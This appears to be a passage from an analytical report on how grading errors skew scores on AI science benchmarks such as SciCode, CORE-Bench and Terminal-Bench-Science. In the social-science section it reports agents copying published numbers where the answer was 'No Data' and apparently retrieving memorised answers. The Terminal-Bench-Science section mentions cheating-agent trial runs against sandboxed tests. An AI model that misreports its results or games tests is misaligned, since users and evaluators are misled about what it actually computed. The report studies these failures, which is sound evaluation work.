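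### SciCode, ScienceAgentBench and CORE-Bench

The measured shares apply to particular libraries, models and definitions of a wrong answer. The 18.5% figure comes from pandapower programs written by ten open-weight models, none of them among today's strongest. The share fell as models became more capable, so it may be lower for a current frontier model. It may also be lower for SciCode, where a wrong function usually has to match the expected output on several inputs to pass. ScienceAgentBench and CORE-Bench are closer to PowerCodeBench in this respect, because they often judge a single run on a single dataset.

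Neither the papers that introduced these three benchmarks nor the later audits by Hu, Tu, Moussa, Nadgir and their colleagues report a comparable false acceptance share from inspecting a sample of passing answers, though some of their results give partial evidence.

For SciCode, the closest figure comes from the regrading by Hu and colleagues. Each model lost six or fewer passes, at most about 4% of its original passes. The figure counts only mistakes that the corrected tests can detect.

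On CORE-Bench v1.1, roughly 40 passes came from agents that rewrote a paper's program. One could count these as answers that matched despite a wrong analysis, but Nadgir and colleagues don't say how many of the rewritten programs were scientifically sound.

The evidence for ScienceAgentBench is weaker because neither its human ratings of programs nor D3-Gym's comparison of grading scripts gives an error rate.

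A direct measurement would be feasible for any of the three. GPT-5.5 passed 160 SciCode subproblems on the original tests, and Wu and colleagues audited about four times as many outputs.

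## What a reported score says about an agent's competence

Anyone who knows how often a grader errs in each direction can work back from an agent's score to its true success rate. Let a be the true success rate, r the rate of false rejection (the fraction of correct answers that the grader marks wrong) and f the miss rate. The observed score p adds up the correct answers that pass and the wrong answers that pass:

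p = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

Solving for a gives

a = (p − f) / (1 − r − f)

In the invented example from the first section, r was 5%, f was 40% and the score was 84%. The formula gives 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80, which was the agent's true success rate.

### Weak agents and strong agents

With the same grader, as the first section showed, a weaker agent has a larger share of wrong passes. Suppose the grader never rejects a correct answer and accepts 5% of wrong ones:

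| True success rate | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Score | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 31% |

At low scores, the correction depends heavily on f, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts. If r, the share of correct answers it rejects, is zero, an observed score of 15% means a true rate of 10.5% when f is 5%, but only 5.6% when f is 10%. For a strong agent, r matters far more than f because the agent gives few wrong answers for the grader to accept. At a true rate of 95%, an f of 40% adds two points to the score, while an r of 20% subtracts 19.

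The formula also gives a minimum score of f, for an agent that is always wrong, and a maximum of 1 − r, for a perfect agent. If the best models stall at 60%, the tasks may be hard, or the grader may be rejecting 40% of correct answers. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. The leading models on SciCode had stalled at about 60% until Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark's prompts and tests.

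Grading errors also shrink the gap between two agents, multiplying it by 1 − r − f. With the first section's error rates, two agents whose true rates differ by 20 points would have scores only 11 points apart.

All this assumes that r and f are the same for every agent, which is often false. On PowerCodeBench, for example, the two set-ups had quite different miss rates. An error rate measured on one agent's answers may therefore be a poor basis for correcting another agent's score.

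An audit of passing answers measures the false acceptance share, s, instead of f. The correction is then a = p(1 − s) / (1 − r), because p(1 − s) is the fraction of all answers that are correct and accepted.

### Tasks with several steps

All-or-nothing scoring catches more wrong answers but also compounds false rejections. If the grader wrongly rejects 20% of correct steps, independently, a correct four-step solution passes only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

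With a miss rate of 5% per step, a chain with one wrong step passes 0.05 × 0.8³ = 2.6% of the time, and one with two wrong steps 0.16% of the time. The table applies the same error rates to an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time:

| | Single step | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 90% | 65.6% |
| Observed score | 72.5% | 27.6% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 2.2% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.7% | 2.7% |

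The observed score for whole chains is less than half the true rate. The last two rows show that the grader misses fewer wrong chains than wrong steps, but passed chains are more likely than passed steps to contain a mistake, because each chain has four places where one could occur.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, but real steps seldom are. Suppose a task doesn't specify a sign convention that affects all four steps, and 20% of correct programs don't use the expected sign. Those programs fail all four steps, and the other 80% pass them all, compared with 41% if the steps were independent. Weak tests can also miss the same error at several steps, as may happen with the missing t₁ in every step of SciCode's Haldane problem.

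Averaging a score over more runs makes it steadier but doesn't correct for faulty tests, because a faulty test rejects the same correct answer every time.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how far an agent's errors can depart from independence. Two coding agents answered 221 questions about 54 papers, about four per paper. Claude Code got 93.4% of the questions right. If its errors were independent, it would have got every question right for about 76% of the papers, and the actual figure was 78.0%. OpenAI's Codex got 62.1% of the questions right. It got every question right for 35.8% of the papers, compared with the 14% to 24% expected if its errors were independent, depending on how the questions were distributed among the papers.

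Codex's errors came in clusters because it often couldn't get a paper's code to run, which could make it miss several questions at once. Most of these errors were probably the agent's own, but grading errors can cluster for similar reasons, such as a shared software environment.

### SciCode on public leaderboards

Many readers see SciCode scores as part of a ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests language models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, gave SciCode a weight of 8% in June 2026 and raised it to 10% in September. It then dropped the benchmark from the version published on 27 October, without giving a specific reason. The science part of the index now consists of Terminal-Bench-Science, with a weight of 15%, and a set of hard physics problems, with 10%.

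While SciCode (Tian et al.) was in the index, Artificial Analysis scored it by subproblem and included the background text in the prompts, both of which raise scores. Princeton's SciCode leaderboard counts whole problems, and its top score is 9.2%, or six of 65 problems. The Princeton team has stopped adding models, so the entries date from 2025, and newer models account for part of the gap between that score and the scores of around 60% elsewhere.

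The unit of scoring can also change the ranking. On SciCode's early leaderboard, GPT-4o solved 25.0% of subproblems and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 21.2%, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2 ranked higher because it had solved two main problems and GPT-4o only one.

Artificial Analysis did fix one source of false rejections. In September 2026, it raised the time limit for each SciCode program from 60 to 300 seconds and regraded the models. It said this would stop slow but correct code from counting as a failure. Its published method still links to the original SciCode data, and its version history lists no switch to SciCode-Verified. Epoch AI takes its SciCode scores from Artificial Analysis, so both sites' scores rely on the same uncorrected tests, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

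The uncorrected tests probably affected the index's scores more than its rankings. On SciCode-Verified, the twelve models that Hu and colleagues tested gained between 29 and 40 points on subproblems. At a weight of 10%, that is three to four index points, about the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in September. But all twelve models would have gained, so the gap between any two of them would have changed by no more than about one point.

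### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science, a collection of longer research tasks, entered the index when SciCode left it. A team led by researchers at Stanford University released version 0.1 in August 2026, with 70 tasks from the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. One task is to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images. Another is to prove an inequality in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent works in a command-line terminal and passes a task only if its results satisfy all of its tests.

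Scientists submitted 920 proposals, and reviewers approved 464 for implementation. According to Terminal-Bench, specialists in the field then checked each finished task for scientific validity, technical reviewers inspected the tests, and another reviewer made a final check.

The *Terminal-Bench-Science* page from Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, describes trial runs that are relevant to both kinds of grading error. An "oracle" run checks that the task is solvable, presumably by submitting a known solution. Another run uses an agent that tries to cheat, which can reveal shortcuts the tests would accept. The tests run in a separate environment from the agent's, so the agent can't tamper with them while it works.

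These safeguards are better than what most of the benchmarks described so far have documented, but a test can still reject good work or accept wrong work. An oracle run shows only that one solution passes, so the test may reject an equally good method that differs from the author's. A cheating agent looks for ways to avoid the work, so running one doesn't show whether the test would catch a wrong analysis done in good faith. The team reports no rate for either kind of error.

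The way the team chose tasks could also raise the rate of false rejection. Reviewers kept tasks that were difficult for the newest models, and a task looks difficult if its test rejects correct answers. Unless reviewers spot the fault, selecting for difficulty makes such tasks more common in the final set than among the proposals. The team plans to retire tasks that turn out to be underspecified.

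The scores rose quickly:

| Model | Developers' leaderboard | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not listed | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5, the best at launch | 30.0% | not given |

The developers ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, while Artificial Analysis ran every model in a simpler agent program called mini-swe-agent. The different software may explain the lower scores in the right-hand column, although chance could account for gaps of four or five points.

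Snorkel AI lists a margin of ±3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra. This equals one standard error for 210 independent trials (70 tasks attempted three times each). A 95% range would be about twice as wide, from 62% to 74%. Even that range is probably too narrow, because three attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. If all three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 5.6 points. The 4.8-point gap between the top two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. None of these margins accounts for errors in the tests.

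A higher score lowers the maximum share of correct answers, r, that the tests could be rejecting. If every pass is genuine, the score can't exceed 1 − r, so the best score at launch, 30%, was compatible with tests that rejected up to 70% of correct answers. GPT-6 Astra's score lowers that limit to about 32% for its own answers, before allowing for chance.

Results also differ by field. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% of its attempts in the mathematical sciences, but about 60% in the life sciences and 59% in the physical sciences. Models may be better at mathematics, but some mathematical tasks are also easier to grade fairly. Lean accepts any valid proof, whereas a test on a biological dataset may favor one of several reasonable analyses.

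### Reproducing social-science papers

Alizadeh and colleagues designed their study to separate an agent's ability from problems in the papers' own code. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and asked only about results that matched the published ones in every run. One question they dropped had produced 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. CORE-Bench's prediction interval for those three runs would accept any answer from about 2.19 to 2.50, so dropping the question kept the grading strict. But this rule also left out analyses with random variation.

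Alizadeh and colleagues also criticize how CORE-Bench chose its papers. All of them come from CodeOcean, which provides ready-made software environments, so the selection favors projects that already reproduce. Only 28 of the papers are in the social sciences. Claude Code and Codex both answered every question about those 28 correctly when the titles and authors were visible. When the researchers removed this information, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

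They conclude that the agents had been retrieving some answers instead of reproducing them. That is plausible for Claude Code, which still produced an answer almost every time but got more of them wrong. Codex's drop is harder to interpret, because 16.7% of its attempts now ended without a usable result, up from none. Either it had previously used what it knew about the papers to get past code that wouldn't run, or removing names from files and folders broke some of the code.

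The new benchmark uses messier collections of code, with missing packages and file paths that work only on the author's computer, which is closer to what a researcher would find. But Alizadeh and colleagues excluded papers whose code failed to produce at least two of the main figures or tables. They acknowledge that their scores probably overestimate how well agents would do with ordinary, incomplete materials.

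For ten questions, they included papers whose data were partly missing, so that the right answer was "No Data". They then repeated the test with a PDF of the published paper, and again with an added instruction to look for defensible analyses that best matched the published results:

| Test | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All 221 questions | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| All questions, with the PDF | 94.5% | 65.4% |
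| All questions, with the PDF and the added instruction | 94.1% | 74.1% |
| Missing data | 100% | 100% |
| Missing data, with the PDF | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Missing data, with the PDF and the added instruction | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Both agents scored slightly higher overall when they had the PDF, but Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of its 30 attempts at the questions with missing data. The agents tended to copy the number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't compute it. The grader marked these answers wrong because its reference value was "No Data". If the reference value had been the published number, the grader would have marked every accurate copy as correct.

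Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of the harm to the added instruction. Their figures support this for Codex, which fell from 90% to 60%. Claude Code did no worse with the instruction than with the PDF alone, so access to the published results was enough to cause the harm there. The percentages are rough because they come from ten questions and three runs.

The scores also depend on how much troubleshooting advice the instructions give. With the prompt that Claude Code used, Codex answered 47.2% of all questions correctly. Alizadeh and colleagues then added advice on missing packages and broken paths, which raised its score to the reported 62.1%. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores themselves now matter less than how they depend on the instructions.

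### Two readings of the same scores

Graders may have understated what strong models can do. Expert reviews of SciCode, CORE-Bench and several sets of physics questions found that many rejected answers were right. The formula also implies that strong agents lose more to false rejections than they can gain from false acceptances. However, most of the reviews started from the agents' failures, and part of the gain in SciCode came from clearer prompts. Neither objection seems large enough to reverse the conclusion for today's best models on these benchmarks.

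On the opposite reading, a matching number overstates competence because the grader doesn't check the method, the source of the number or the choice of problem. The best evidence on method is PowerCodeBench's false acceptance share of 18.5%. The copied results in the social-science study show the same weakness in checking sources. A right number is often all the user needs from a single calculation, but it isn't enough for a program that someone will run again on other data, even if false acceptances and copying become rarer as models improve.

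The two readings disagree partly about what a should measure, so they conflict less than they seem to. If success means getting the right number, r and f account for all the grader's mistakes, and the first reading fits strong agents well. If success means doing the requested analysis, some right numbers count as failures, which raises f. If success means doing research, no value of r or f can correct the score, because the benchmark supplies the question, the data and usually the quantity to report.

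The Terminal-Bench-Science team also wants agents to carry out technical workflows while scientists define the questions and interpret the results. Alizadeh and colleagues tested a small part of the scientists' work by asking agents to infer a study's research questions from its code and data. Claude Code recovered 73.5% of the questions, but it recovered all of them for only a third of the papers. This task is also much easier than finding a question worth asking, because someone else has already turned the question into code.

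There is less evidence from complete work assignments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the organization's standard for employees. The tasks come from a single organization that studies AI, so the results are weak evidence about laboratory science, but they show that a model can have the highest combined benchmark score and still do work that an employer would not accept.
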